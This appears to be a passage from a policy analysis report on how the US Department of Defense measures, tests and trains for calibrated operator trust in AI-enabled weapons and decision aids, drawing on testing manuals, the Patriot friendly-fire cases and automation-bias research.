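Each F is the soldier's position on one factor, and each a, called a loading, is how strongly that factor affects the answer to the question. If a survey measures a single attitude, one factor should account for most of the pattern in the answers. If it measures several aspects of trust, the factors should correspond to those aspects, as they do for understanding and performance in TOAST.

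The Army's survey produced four factors. One represented whether the device worked and followed the mission plan, another negligence or danger, and a third how the device compared with a soldier. The last, "an odd outcome" in the paper's words, contained positive questions about trust that had negative loadings. Mezzacappa and colleagues concluded that this version of the survey "may not be a clear measure of trust". They partly blamed confusing questions and questions that asked two things at once.

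The negative loadings may matter less than they seem to. Reversing the signs of both a₄ and F₄ in the formula leaves every predicted answer unchanged, so a factor with all negative loadings is equivalent to one with all positive loadings. The fact that the trust questions formed their own set is more worrying. If soldiers' opinions about function and danger made up their trust, one would expect the trust questions to group with those opinions. The soldiers may have taken "trust" to mean something else, or the result may be an accident of a small sample. The three events had 67 participants in total, and researchers usually want a few hundred for this kind of analysis.

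The laboratory had money, access to soldiers and advice from experienced ones, yet its survey questions did not clearly measure trust. A program office that wrote a few trust questions of its own without running such a check would probably do no better, and wouldn't find out. Razin and Alexander recommend that organizations use validated surveys and fund research to develop new ones where none is suitable.

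### Broken equipment and unfinished analysis

The live-fire event came closest to testing whether soldiers' trust follows a weapon's performance. Mezzacappa and colleagues divided 18 soldiers into three groups, which used the drone with different levels of success. If soldiers in the more successful groups had come to trust the drone more, that would have been evidence that its performance caused their trust, which is the stricter criterion for appropriate trust.

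The exercise ended when all three drones had broken. The quadruped also malfunctioned. Six soldiers trained with it, but only four zeroed its gun (adjusted the sights to match where the rounds land) and finished a round of practice. The researchers had planned for the soldiers to go on to live fire at fixed targets.

Mezzacappa and colleagues rightly call the loss of the drones an important data point on soldiers' trust, since a soldier who has watched every drone break has good reason to distrust them. But the loss also undermines the comparison between groups. Razin and Alexander cite research in which people never began to trust systems that performed below some level between 70 and 85 percent, depending on the task. If all three groups came to consider the drone useless, their answers would be little evidence of how trust responds to differences among working weapons.

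Such differences would have been hard to detect at the event even with sturdier drones. Suppose each group had six soldiers and their ratings varied as widely as those at Fort Carson, with a standard deviation of 30 points on a 100-point scale. Two groups' averages would have to differ by about 39 points for chance to be an unlikely explanation. Comparing the changes in each soldier's rating between the surveys would lower this threshold, because it removes some of the variation due to temperament.

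The 2025 paper reports no trust scores or reliance figures. Mezzacappa and colleagues were still collecting and processing data and had not finished analyzing the recordings. They expected future funding for CaTE to pay for a full interpretation. So far, the study shows that researchers can gather evidence about trust during realistic exercises, but not whether soldiers trusted these weapons too much or too little.

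### Whether user trust was measurable in 2022

The glossary's claim that no method existed was false in 2022, at least as psychologists use the word "measure". Jian and colleagues' questionnaire was 22 years old. Researchers at an institute that works for the department had tested TOAST on people with military ties in 2020, and the Army had by then collected trust ratings from soldiers at Fort Carson. Razin and Alexander stated in 2024 that trust can be measured.

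The department had no validated way to measure whether soldiers' trust in an AI weapon was appropriate, and the Army study suggests that this was still true in 2025. Part of the difficulty is measuring how trustworthy the weapon is. Razin and Alexander consider trustworthiness easier to define than trust but often harder to measure in practice, since testers may need access to a system's code and instruments to record what it does. In *Measuring and Influencing Trustworthiness of AI Enabled Systems*, slides for the department's developmental testing office, Pomales and Charnetzki (2025) propose a checklist for scoring a system's trustworthiness. But even if a drone scored 80 percent on the checklist, nobody could say whether a soldier's trust rating of 5 out of 7 on TOAST was too high.

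Testers could avoid this problem for one part of trust by asking soldiers to forecast, for example, how many of a drone's next 50 drops will hit the target. If they expect 45 hits and the drone achieves 30, they trust its accuracy too much. Testers need enough drops to estimate the drone's accuracy, since six hits in ten would be compatible with a true hit rate anywhere from about 26 to 88 percent. Forecasts also work only for events that happen often enough to count. Soldiers could say how likely they think the drone is to attack a friendly unit, but testers would need very many trials, most of them probably simulated, to find out whether the soldiers were right.

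## How testing rules take up the terms

Testers could ask soldiers for such forecasts in almost any field test, but they mostly collect what the test plan calls for, and program offices write test plans to satisfy the department's rules. For AI, those rules go back to the Pathway's second tenet, Warfighter Trust. There, the Department of Defense (2022) promised a testing framework that would combine algorithm confidence metrics, real-time monitoring and user feedback. Several offices then had to turn this promise into tools, manuals and guidance that programs could use in their test plans.

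### Algorithm confidence

Suppose a detector gives a score of 0.9 to 200 of the objects it marks as trucks, and 150 of them are trucks. If the scores were accurate, about 180 would be. The detector was right 75 percent of the time instead of 90 percent, a gap of 0.15, and chance is very unlikely to explain a gap that large over 200 detections. With 20 detections and 15 correct, the gap would be the same, but a detector with accurate scores would get 15 or fewer right about 4 percent of the time.

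Testers can repeat this for every range of scores and average the gaps. The result is the expected calibration error:

ECE = Σ (n / N) × |a − s|

The sum runs over groups of detections with similar scores. For each group, n is the number of detections, a is the share that were correct and s is the average score. N is the total number of detections. If the same detector also gave a score of 0.6 to 300 objects, and 180 of them were trucks, the second group would have no gap between a and s. The ECE would be (200/500) × 0.15 + (300/500) × 0 = 0.06.

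All of the error is in the high-scoring detections, which operators are most likely to act on, even though the overall ECE seems acceptable. ECE also depends on how testers group the scores. It covers only the objects that the detector marked, so a detector that misses half the trucks can have an ECE of zero.

Engineers could easily remove the gap by making the detector report 0.75 wherever it used to report 0.9. But suppose 100 of the 200 detections came from open desert, where 95 were correct, and 100 came from towns, where 55 were. The ECE would be zero, even though the new score would be 20 points too low in the desert and 20 points too high in towns. If the unit then moved into a town, its operators would see a badly wrong score that had passed its calibration test.

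An accurate score is still valuable. If acting on a false detection is eight times as bad as ignoring a real truck, an operator should act only when the chance of a truck is above 8/9, or about 89 percent. An operator who believes the original score of 0.9 will act on all 200 detections. If ignoring one truck counts as a loss of 1, acting on the 50 false detections produces a loss of 400, while ignoring all 200 detections would have produced a loss of 150. An operator who saw a score of 0.75 would have had a reason to hold back or check.

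But the operator has to read the score, understand it as a probability and know roughly where the threshold lies. Some operators will treat 0.75 as "probably a truck" and act, while others will discount it after a morning of false alarms. Operators also have to combine the score with their own information. One who can see that the object is in a town should go below 0.75, but one who lowers the estimate because of a shadow may be counting the shadow twice, since the model may have already allowed for it. In the experiment with images of blood cells, people who saw well-calibrated probabilities did not become better calibrated themselves. A calibrated score is therefore evidence about the detector, and testers have to measure the operator separately.

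### Monitoring and feedback

Real-time monitoring is limited because usually nobody in the field knows right away which detections are correct. Software can track whether the images or scores have started to differ from those in the test. A difference is a useful warning that the test results may no longer apply, but it doesn't give the new error rate.

User feedback could supply some of the missing answers, but operators report only the errors they notice. If they notice 10 of the 50 false detections, the log will list 190 of 200 detections as correct, or 95 percent, and a reported confidence of 0.9 will look too low. Operators who trust the detector most will probably notice the fewest errors, so the more they overtrust it, the less evidence of overtrust there will be in the log. A program office that relied on complaints might then conclude that its users' high confidence was justified.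 To avoid this, someone would have to check a random sample of all detections, including those nobody complained about.

### The testing tasks and their products

The Defense Department divided the work on testing into numbered lines of effort. Two of the resulting documents matter most for operators. *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets procedures for operational tests of AI, and the *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) advises the government teams that run developmental tests.

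| Line of effort | Task | Related product |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2.1.1 | A testing framework, with guidance for turning ethical principles into "testable conjectures" | CDAO's test strategy frameworks, covered in the guidebook |
| 2.1.2 | Tools for testers, including templates and a library of metrics | A trustworthiness metric, still a proposal in September 2025 |
| 2.1.3 | A test range and a central repository of tools | Unclear |
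| 2.1.4 | Best practices, and updates to the official rules | Manual 5000.101 and the guidebook |
| 2.1.5 | Regular updates to CDAO's human systems integration framework | CDAO's April 2024 framework for testing human systems integration |
| 2.2.3 | Guidance on monitoring systems after fielding and on reports from operators | The monitoring plans that Manual 5000.101 requires |
| 4.2 | A process for writing testable requirements, and a repository of them | Unclear |

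The phrase "testable conjectures" was promising, because a conjecture is testable only if some result would show it to be false. The traceability principle, for example, says that relevant staff should have "an appropriate understanding" of the technology. A tester can't check that directly, but could check the conjecture that operators who have finished the standard course can forecast the detector's errors better than someone who knows only its average accuracy. CDAO had the task of writing such conjectures for common technologies and missions, and writing them for justified confidence would have answered much of the question the Pathway left open.

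The library in line of effort 2.1.2 was to include metrics for "trustworthiness and confidence". This phrase could refer to the accuracy of a detector's scores, the statistical confidence in a test result, or the confidence of operators. The department may mainly have meant the scores, since the description of the tenet mentions algorithm confidence. In that case, a complete library could include the ECE but no measure of people's confidence.

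Under line of effort 2.2.3, program offices were to monitor their systems after fielding and give operators a way to report changes in performance, unexpected behavior and "disengagement" (switching the system off). Reports of disengagement are more useful than most opinion surveys because they record whether operators relied on the system. They can show that an operator switched off a good detector, but they miss cases where an operator accepted a false detection.

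The test range may still have been unfinished four years later. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (June 2026) ordered a plan for computing resources that should include "the establishment of an AI test range for national security use cases". The memorandum also covers the intelligence agencies, so the department may have had its own range by then.

The tasks under 4.2 could have mattered most for setting a pass mark. A program's formal requirements determine what a system has to achieve, and testers check whether it does. If a requirement capped the share of false detections that trained operators may accept, testers would have to measure that share. But the department replaced its joint requirements system, JCIDS, with a new process in January 2026, according to the *Policies and Guides Change Log* from DAU, the university that trains the department's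 acquisition staff. Officials would have had to carry over any steps for AI that they had written into the old system.

### What operational testers must evaluate

Manual 5000.101 took effect on 9 December 2024 and seems to still be in force. It comes from the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), which oversees operational testing across the department. The manual links test plans directly to the strategy by having CDAO issue guidance on how programs can show that they follow the Pathway.

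The manual names accuracy, precision and recall as metrics for the AI model. Precision is the share of marked objects that are trucks, and recall is the share of trucks that the detector marks. None of the three metrics depends on whether the detector's confidence scores are accurate. The 200 detections with a score of 0.9 have a precision of 75 percent, and they would have the same precision if the detector had scored them at 0.75 or 0.99. Programs may add other metrics and so can test algorithm confidence, but the manual doesn't mention it.

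Paragraph 3.3.a(3) addresses operators under "human-machine integration". It lists eight things that testers must evaluate when they judge whether a system is effective and suitable.

| What testers evaluate | Could it measure calibration? |
| --- | --- |
| (a) The tasks the system and its user are meant to do | No, but a measurement needs this information |
| (b) Usability | No. People can overtrust a system that is easy to use |
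| (c) Accuracy, unintended actions, response time and workload | Half of it: the system's record |
| (d) How well the user can predict and interpret the system's actions, including outside its normal limits | Yes, if users make their predictions before they see the results |
| (e) "The existence of confidence between the user and the DoD system" | Not as written |
| (f) The user's ability to recognize and react to unexpected behavior | Partly, because it covers only the system's failures |
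| (g) Instructions and other resources for users | No |
| (h) Effectiveness and suitability of the human-machine team | Only indirectly |

Item (d) is the best of these. Testers could show operators a scene, ask how likely the detector is to get it right, and compare the answers with what happens. The detector was right in 95 of 100 desert cases and 55 of 100 town cases. An operator who knows this would still say "right" for every case if the only choices were "right" and "wrong", because even in towns the detector is right more often than not. Those forecasts would be correct 75 percent of the time, the same as those of an operator who doesn't know that the detector does worse in towns. If testers ask for probabilities, the first operator can answer 95 percent for desert cases and 55 percent for town cases, for a Brier score of 0.1475 (lower is better). The second can do no better than 75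 percent for every case, which scores 0.1875. A test team could satisfy the manual with either form of the question, but only asking for probabilities would show which operator understands the detector.

Item (f) has a similar problem. Suppose testers cause failures in 20 of 200 trials, and two crews each step in on 18 of the failures. One crew also steps in on 9 of the 180 normal trials, and the other on 90. Both crews react equally well to unexpected behavior, but the second also interrupts the system in half of the normal trials, which makes it nearly useless. Testers need to count interventions in both failed and normal trials to know whether reliance is calibrated.

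Item (c) defines workload strangely, as "how much work the system can handle". In research on human performance, workload normally means how heavily a task burdens a person, which is important because tired or overloaded operators check less. A team that followed item (c)'s definition literally would measure the machine's capacity and might never record whether the operator had time to look at its output.

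Item (e) comes closest to the Pathway's language and is the least useful. "Existence" suggests that confidence is either present or absent, so a tester could pass any crew that feels confident in its equipment. A Patriot crew in 2003 would probably have passed. "Between" wrongly suggests that the system also has confidence in the user. The item includes the user's ability to interpret the system's decisions, but people can follow an explanation and still misjudge how often the system fails. If a system performs badly, the tester should report that confidence does not exist, but an official reading the report could easily mistake this for a problem with the soldiers.

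A sensible test team can work around this by interpreting "confidence" as confidence that matches the accuracy measured under (c), and using the forecasts from (d) to check the match. The manual allows that reading but doesn't require it, because its glossary defines neither trust nor confidence. Two teams acting in good faith could test the same detector with the same soldiers and reach opposite findings under item (e).

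The department set no pass mark for any of the eight items. Developers may retrain a model until it reaches the performance levels in the program's requirements, but there is no corresponding step for users whose confidence turns out to be wrong. The manual also requires testers to define "adequacy criteria", but its examples concern whether the test data are varied and realistic enough. A test can be adequate in that sense and still produce a result that nobody knows how to judge.

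Programs can set a pass mark in their test strategies, which must include a plan for evaluating the human-machine team, a plan for monitoring the system, and the measures that testers will have to repeat after fielding. A program manager who wanted to know whether operators' confidence was justified could write a tolerance into the team evaluation plan and repeat the measurement whenever the model changed. The manual permits this but leaves it to the manager, who must also meet a schedule, to decide whether to do it.

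### Language models

Manual 5000.101 doesn't apply to generative AI or to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. The department said that test procedures for these types were not yet mature and that it would update the manual when they were. It concentrated on supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples with known answers, as most truck detectors do. However, test plans must still account for "hallucinations", which are mainly a problem of generative AI. The glossary defines them as generated content that is nonsensical or unfaithful to its source.

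The manual's eight items, some of them weak, therefore don't cover an officer's use of a language model to summarize intelligence or draft a plan. The developmental guidebook doesn't cover it either, since its first release leaves generative AI to later ones. The Department of Defense's developmental testing office describes the methods and tools for assessing AI as "still emerging" on its web page, *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*. General rules on operational testing presumably still apply when a program builds a language model into a larger system, but they weren't written for software that can answer the same question differently each time.

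The 2026 memorandum could eventually cover these models because, unlike the manual, its testing requirement doesn't exclude generative AI. The White House gave the department and the intelligence agencies 120 days, until early October 2026, to submit standard methods for testing national security AI. White House officials will review the methods first, and some may be classified, so most users of the models may never see some of the rules. The Secretary of War is to act through the director of the National Security Agency, so the methods might deal more with security than with whether people rely on the output appropriately.

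The same memorandum tells agencies to make the most advanced models "broadly available to national security professionals without delay". They had 120 days to change their procurement rules for that purpose, the same period they had for submitting the test methods. If both were on schedule, officials would be ready to buy the models quickly at about the time reviewers first saw a standard way to test them. The memorandum also uses "confidence" in a new way, to describe trust in the supply of AI. It says people who protect the country should have "full confidence that those tools will be available when they matter most", which an officer could have even if a model is often wrong.

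### Advice for developmental testers

The developmental guidebook of February 2025 has less force than the manual but uses a better concept, "calibrated trust." Its summary lists this among the areas where testing will be critical, together with human systems integration and unexpected behavior. The practical reason it gives for testing these areas early is to avoid expensive rework. If engineers learn during development that operators can't tell good detections from bad ones, they can change the display. If testers discover this in the final operational test, the program may be inclined to make a minor addition to the training course instead.

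The department also acknowledged in the guidebook that results from AI tests are hard to generalize, as Pinelis had warned in 2021. If testers can't say how accurate a detector will be next month, they can't say how much trust in it will be appropriate then, and operators will need to correct their confidence regularly using monitoring results.

The trustworthiness metric that Pomales and Charnetzki proposed in September 2025 covers the system's side of the comparison. Test leads and program managers work through checklists about how a program is developing its AI. The requirements checklist has 14 entries, including whether end users helped write the requirements, whether there are procedures for monitoring the model, and whether users can correct its recommendations. The answers shape the test plan. If the developers have defined the hardware's limits, testers should test up to them, and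 otherwise they should continue until the hardware fails.

This is a sensible and easy way to decide where to look for problems. But the checklist records choices made during development, and good choices can still produce a poor detector. A program might involve users, log everything and plan for retraining, but produce a model that is right only 60 percent of the time. It would still score high, and soldiers who relied on the score would trust the detector too much. Pomales and Charnetzki also borrow a definition of trustworthiness from information security, based on how well a system protects the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information. A secure system could do well by that definition even if it mistook buses for missile launchers. They were still looking for partners to try out their recommendations, so they had no results showing whether systems with higher scores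 were better.

### Autonomous weapons

DoD Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, sets a stricter rule for weapons. It covers both autonomous weapons and semi-autonomous ones, which attack targets that a person has selected. The January 2023 edition requires designers to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It defines "appropriate" no better than the Pathway does, but its clauses on testing and training are more concrete.

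Testers have to show that a weapon works as expected in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts and tries to defeat it. If the system changes after its operational test, the program has to test it again to check that its safety features still work. Trained operators must be able to understand the controls easily, see what state the weapon is in and know how to switch its functions on and off. Training has to teach operators and commanders what the weapon can and can't do in realistic conditions. Senior officials must also approve some autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding, so they can stop a program whose evidence is too thin.

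An operator who understood a weapon's abilities and limits would have much of what justified confidence requires. A tester could check that understanding with the forecasts described under item (d). But the directive doesn't require that test or set a level of understanding, so a program could try to meet the clause by showing that everyone completed a course. The directive also leaves out many tools that influence who gets attacked. Software that only recommends targets to a person is arguably not a weapon system, even when the person approves nearly every recommendation.

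In NSPM-11, the White House gave the department 90 days to update the directive and required a review every year after that. The update had to respect the chain of command and fit a policy of removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) questioned whether 90 days was enough to analyze the risks to American troops, and asked how the new version would prevent friendly fire caused by autonomous weapons or targeting recommendations. He also warned that adversaries might cause such incidents by manipulating systems that the department had fielded in haste. The risk of manipulation is another reason why good test results may not justify a soldier's confidence in a system in combat.

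In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) argued for updating the directive's definitions without replacing them. The definitions also matter for trust, because they determine which operators must complete the training and which systems must undergo the tests. The deadline passed in early September. That week, the Washington Examiner opinion article *Trump's AI mandate* argued that building human control into the weapons would do more good than defining them. The department doesn't appear to have announced a new version by early December, so the 2023 text probably still applies.

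| Text | Force | What it has on operators |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The Pathway (2022) | Assigns tasks to offices | Justified confidence as a goal |
| Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Binding for autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons | Understanding of what a weapon can and can't do |
| Manual 5000.101 (2024) | Binding for operational tests of the AI it covers | Prediction, reaction to unexpected behavior, and the "existence" of confidence |
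| Developmental guidebook (2025) | Advice | Calibrated trust as an area to test |
| Trustworthiness metric (2025) | Proposal | Users' involvement in development, but not their reliance |
| NSPM-11 (2026) | Orders agencies to write rules and test methods | Training in AI's capabilities and limitations |

Of these six texts, only the guidebook uses the concept of calibrated trust, and testers do not have to follow it. Operational testers could measure calibration, but a binding instruction requires them to check whether confidence exists.

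### Fewer people to interpret the rules

Vague rules can work well if experienced people apply them. If a test plan covered item (e) with a single survey question, an expert reviewer could send it back and ask for forecasts or a record of accepted and rejected detections. After a few reviews like this, program staff would learn what the office expected, and the practice might become stricter than the written rules.

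DOT&E was in a position to do this because it reviews and approves test plans for the programs on its oversight list and, under the manual, decides whether those programs may depart from the procedures. But in May 2025, less than six months after the manual took effect, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ended the office's contractor support and ordered it cut to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior executive, about half its previous staff. He argued that the office duplicated work done elsewhere and that the cuts would save money and speed up weapons delivery.

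Operational testing continues despite the cuts. The military services' own test agencies plan and run the tests, and they must still follow the manual. But the services also want the systems they are testing, so they have more reason than an outside office like DOT&E to accept a weak test of a popular one. People who think DOT&E mostly added delay could instead expect the same tests with less paperwork.

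AI also gives reviewers more work. DOT&E wrote that the complexity of software and AI models "cannot be adequately tested in dedicated operational tests alone", so testers need data from the whole life of a system. Reviewers have to examine training data, simulations and monitoring plans as well as a final test, and repeat some of this when a model changes. With half the staff, they will probably have to review fewer systems or review each one less closely. A hurried reviewer will probably still check accuracy and response time, because they come with numbers that are quick to check. Establishing whether operators' confidence is justified takes longer, and a hurried reviewer could instead accept a statement that they are confident.

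## How training is supposed to produce justified confidence

Operators who say they are confident in a system may have good reason to be if their training taught them when it works and when it fails. The department relied on this idea in the second tenet, where operators are supposed to gain justified confidence through familiarity and proficiency.

For training to produce justified confidence, a course has to teach operators how often a system is wrong and under what conditions. Operators have to believe the course, adjust their confidence to match, and remember the lesson when they have seconds to decide.

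Five of the strategy's lines of effort bear most directly on building justified confidence through training. Under 2.2.1, vendors provide training and manuals before the department fields a system. Under 2.2.2, operators get feedback on the system's status and procedures for activating and deactivating its functions. The other three, 6.2.1 to 6.2.3, belong to the AI Workforce tenet and cover standard curricula and standards for positions.

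It makes sense for vendors to explain how their systems work, since they know them best. But vendors also benefit when soldiers trust their products, and a vendor's manual is more likely to describe what a detector can do than how often it fails in snow. The department could correct for this by having its own testers supply the error rates. Line of effort 2.2.2 gives operators control over a system, but they need to know when to switch off a function as well as how.

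None of the five tasks requires operators to show calibrated reliance.

### The AI workforce and the operators

The AI Workforce tenet mainly concerns people whose jobs are about AI, such as the computer scientists who build it. Most operators use AI to do other jobs. A good curriculum that teaches engineers how to train a detector might do very little for infantry soldiers, who need to know, for example, that it misses trucks in shadow.

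The department has had trouble even identifying the first group. In a December 2023 audit, GAO found that the department could not fully identify who belonged to its AI workforce or which positions required AI skills. Officials had described the relevant work roles and picked out some occupations. But they had not assigned responsibility for the remaining steps, such as recording the roles in personnel databases and developing a qualification program, or set a timeline for them.

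The department replied in August 2024 that it would record the roles by September 2026 and finish assigning responsibility by March 2027, but said it needed more money. As of September 2025, it had given GAO no further information. Two of GAO's three recommendations were still open, and the department had partly addressed the third, on making its workforce plans consistent.

The department can't apply position standards properly until it knows which positions they cover. But even a complete list of AI jobs would be of limited use for operators, because Maven alone has more than 100,000 users and the list would probably leave out most of them. It would be simpler to attach the training to the system, so that everyone who uses a detector takes the course on that detector.

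### Knowledge and automation bias

Much of the case for training assumes that people who know more about AI are less prone to automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation despite contrary evidence or to miss what it omits. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested this with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants did an identification task in a national security setting with help from a human or AI decision aid, which the researchers described as either highly competent or less competent.

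Horowitz and Kahn found a nonlinear relationship between knowledge of AI and bias. People with the least experience of AI were slightly more likely to be averse to its advice. Those with a little knowledge were prone to automation bias, and the effect leveled off among those with the most knowledge. The researchers compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they know.

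If training has the same effect, a short introductory course could make some soldiers worse at judging when to trust AI. A recruit who began with too little trust might finish the course with too much.

The experiment doesn't show that training has this effect, because the researchers measured participants' background in AI rather than assigning it. People who know a lot about AI may also differ from others in education or in how carefully they answer. The participants were also ordinary adults, whereas soldiers practice a task many times and face worse consequences for mistakes. Horowitz (2026), writing about AI and nuclear stability, suggests that automation bias may become less likely as knowledge and experience grow. That is plausible, but a bias that levels off could still be strong.

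A soldier can also learn how neural networks work in general without learning that a particular detector fails in towns. The Army Research Laboratory report *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2006) cites experiments in which people managed imperfect automation well enough if they had been told in advance how and why it went wrong. It also repeats Lee and See's advice that training should cover how reliable a system is, what causes its failures, and how the situation affects them.

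More reliable systems make this training harder. Hawley and colleagues cite research in which failures did more damage when the automation was usually right, because people had stopped checking. Operators also checked the underlying information less carefully when the system recommended a decision than when it only displayed the facts. Practice may not solve this. In the experiment with blood-cell images, it made some novices better calibrated but gave them no clear advantage in resolution.

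### What Patriot crews learned

The Army had trained and certified the Patriot crews involved in the two friendly-fire incidents of 2003. In automatic mode, the Patriot system fires unless an operator stops it. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Secretary of Defense, considered both this design and the crews' trained trust in the software necessary for heavy missile attacks, when people would be too slow.

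The war in Iraq was very different. In 30 days, Patriot units engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles and, by mistake, two friendly aircraft, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. The two mistakes give an error rate of about 0.005 percent of sorties, but 18 percent of the system's 11 engagements.

If the enemy had launched 1,000 missiles and the system had made the same two mistakes, only 0.2 percent of its engagements would have been wrong. Even if a crew had correctly learned that Patriot almost never mistakes a friendly aircraft for a missile, they couldn't have judged from that alone whether the next "missile" was real, because that also depended on how many missiles the enemy was firing. The crews couldn't have known the 18 percent figure in advance, but a good course could have taught them to be more suspicious when there were many friendly aircraft in the sky and very few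 missiles.

*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes how the shootdowns happened. The system classified a British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and the rules allowed the crew to fire in self-defense. Commanders then had units keep their launchers on standby to allow a second look before the system fired. Later, radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers brought to ready, intending only to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired, and the interceptor's seeker found a Navy F-18.

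According to Hawley, the director either didn't know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot under pressure. Line of effort 2.2.2 addresses this kind of mistake. A warning on the display that the system would fire as soon as a launcher was ready might have saved the F-18, though it would not have shown that the track was false.

An Army board of inquiry recommended reprimanding the director because it judged that the available evidence was sufficient to stop the engagement after launch. Hawley, who led the Army Research Laboratory's work on the incidents, calls this hindsight bias and argues that the crews did what the Army had trained them to do. Both could be right, since the evidence may have been on the screen and the crews' training may have discouraged them from looking for it. The board itself criticized the training for emphasizing "rote drills" over judgment and called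 Patriot "too lethal" for "crews trained to such a limited standard".

Better training might still not have prevented the shootdowns. The Defense Science Board also blamed the electronic system for identifying friendly aircraft, which performed very poorly, and weak communications that left batteries isolated. Ding (2024) examined four military accidents or operations, including the Patriot shootdowns, and concluded that software choices by procurement officials and contractors were central to the risk in each. Inadequate testing also limits training, because instructors can't teach a pattern of errors that nobody has found. Razin and Alexander write that prewar tests included only hundreds of simulated aircraft trajectories, while many of the real flights had features that no test had covered.

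But they could have taught crews that the system made mistakes. It had reportedly nearly engaged friendly aircraft in the 1991 Gulf War, and in 1992 Hawley wrote an unpublished paper warning the Army about the risks of automation in air defense. After the Gulf War, the Army used less experienced crews and trained them less.

### Completing the course

After 2003, Army instructors added incidents like the shootdowns to training and taught trainees how to question the system's classifications. But when the Army Research Laboratory observed a unit preparing for a test of new Patriot software in 2005 and 2006, it found that individuals and crews were missing their performance objectives. The unit was still completing its training events, so an office that counted only completed events would have reported that the training was on track.

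In 2013, DOT&E wrote that Patriot training "remains inadequate to prepare operators for complex Patriot engagements". Four years later, Hawley reported that incidents like those of 2003 still occurred in operational tests, especially when events did not follow the script.

One possible reason is that the courses were too short. Hawley and colleagues compared the Army's training times with those for two similar jobs.

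| Job | Time to qualify | Some of the requirements |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US Army Patriot officer, around 2005 | About 8 months | As little as 4 months of training on the job |
| Israeli Patriot officer | At least 31 months | Hands-on exams, repeated after qualification |
| US air traffic controller for long-distance flights | 28 to 40 months | Demonstrated performance and a mentor's approval |

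They cite an estimate that a novice needs at least 5,000 hours of practice, about two years of full-time work, to become an entry-level expert in a complex skill. They don't claim that the Israelis or the air traffic authorities found the right length, and longer training that taught blind trust would only have made matters worse. But Israeli operators automatically lose their place on alert crews if they fail an exam, so they must maintain their skills to stay qualified.

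Organizations can use similar technology in very different ways. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) compares the Army's Patriot with the Navy's Aegis, a ship-based air defense system, and identifies training, processes and policies as influences on automation bias. In 1988, the USS *Vincennes*, an Aegis cruiser, shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Hawley and colleagues, the Navy then spent more than ten years on research and concluded that crews must practice adapting to unclear situations as a team.

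### What personnel receive in 2026

Few users of the department's newer AI tools could spend 31 months learning them. Nichols (2026) reports in *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It* that GenAI.mil, which gives personnel access to generative AI, has reached 1.5 million users. Most of them don't need a long course. A clerk who uses AI to draft a routine memo, for example, can usually read it through and fix it. An analyst who uses it to summarize 50 intelligence reports has a harder problem, because noticing what the summary omits means going back to the reports.

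The Air Force launched AI training for all its airmen in 2026 (Aviation A2Z, *US Air Force launches AI training program for all airmen*, 2026). It was also experimenting with AI that prepares promotion and award packages, though people would still make the selections. Preparing these packages is a low-tech job, but it calls for calibrated reliance. If the AI leaves out a deployment, the package may still look complete, and the board could pass over a deserving sergeant without anyone noticing.

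The think tank RAND has proposed building AI skills in the Air Force through "stackable certificates", short qualifications that people add up over time (Stassis, 2026, *Air Force should regard AI as readiness issue across critical career fields*). Certificates would let the service match the amount of training to the job. But Horowitz and Kahn's results are a reason to check how the first certificate affects people's reliance on AI, since a little knowledge may lead those who stop there to trust it too much.

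The Air Force's discussion of AI agents, which carry out tasks with less supervision, is largely about making people willing to use them. *Will airmen trust AI?* (Tucker, 2026) reports that getting leaders and operators comfortable with agents will require new doctrine, training and permissions. Frank Kendall, a former Air Force secretary, considers simulations and exercises the key to boosting operators' trust in semiautonomous drones that fly alongside crewed aircraft, according to *Trust between operators, CCAs starts with simulations* (Stassis, 2026). Exercises are a good way to learn about a drone, but organizers who expect trust to rise may be tempted to leave out the situations in which the drone fails.

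Industry faces the same temptation. At a September 2026 conference panel, Michael Hiatt of the defense company Epirus said that trust is crucial when operators have only seconds to stop incoming drones (Barrett, 2026, *‘It’s not science fiction’*). Hiatt wants people to approve the system's actions at first, but eventually only to start it and then stay outside the loop. Nearly all the judgment about when to trust the system would then have to come before operators switched it on.

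Major General Luke Cropsey, who manages the Air Force's battle network programs, prefers to keep the uses of AI narrow at first. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*, he argues that people can then check the results because they still have "a fairly good intuition" of what those should look like. This is sensible, but the intuition presumably comes from having done the job without AI. Hawley and colleagues raise the concern that automation can filter out the information from which novices would have learned, though they leave open whether operators need to learn on less automated equipment first. A planner who has only ever chosen among AI-generated plans may never acquire the intuition Cropsey is counting on. The department could test this by teaching some planners to plan by hand before giving them the tool.

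### A standard for justified confidence

The Army already uses most of the concepts needed for a training standard. Hawley and colleagues define a competency as a set of skills that a person performs "to a specific standard under specific conditions". For the truck detector, a standard could require soldiers to review a set of cases that includes planted errors, and specify what share of the errors they must catch and how many correct outputs they may reject.

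Suppose an exam has 100 outputs, 80 correct and 20 with planted errors. To pass, a soldier must catch at least 16 errors and reject no more than 8 correct outputs. The table shows how different soldiers would do.

| Soldier | Errors caught, of 20 | Correct outputs rejected, of 80 | Chance of passing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accepts everything | 0 | 0 | None |
| Rejects everything | 20 | 80 | None |
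| Rejects half at random | About 10 | About 40 | Almost none |
| Usually catches 60% of errors and rejects 5% of correct outputs | About 12 | About 4 | About 5% |
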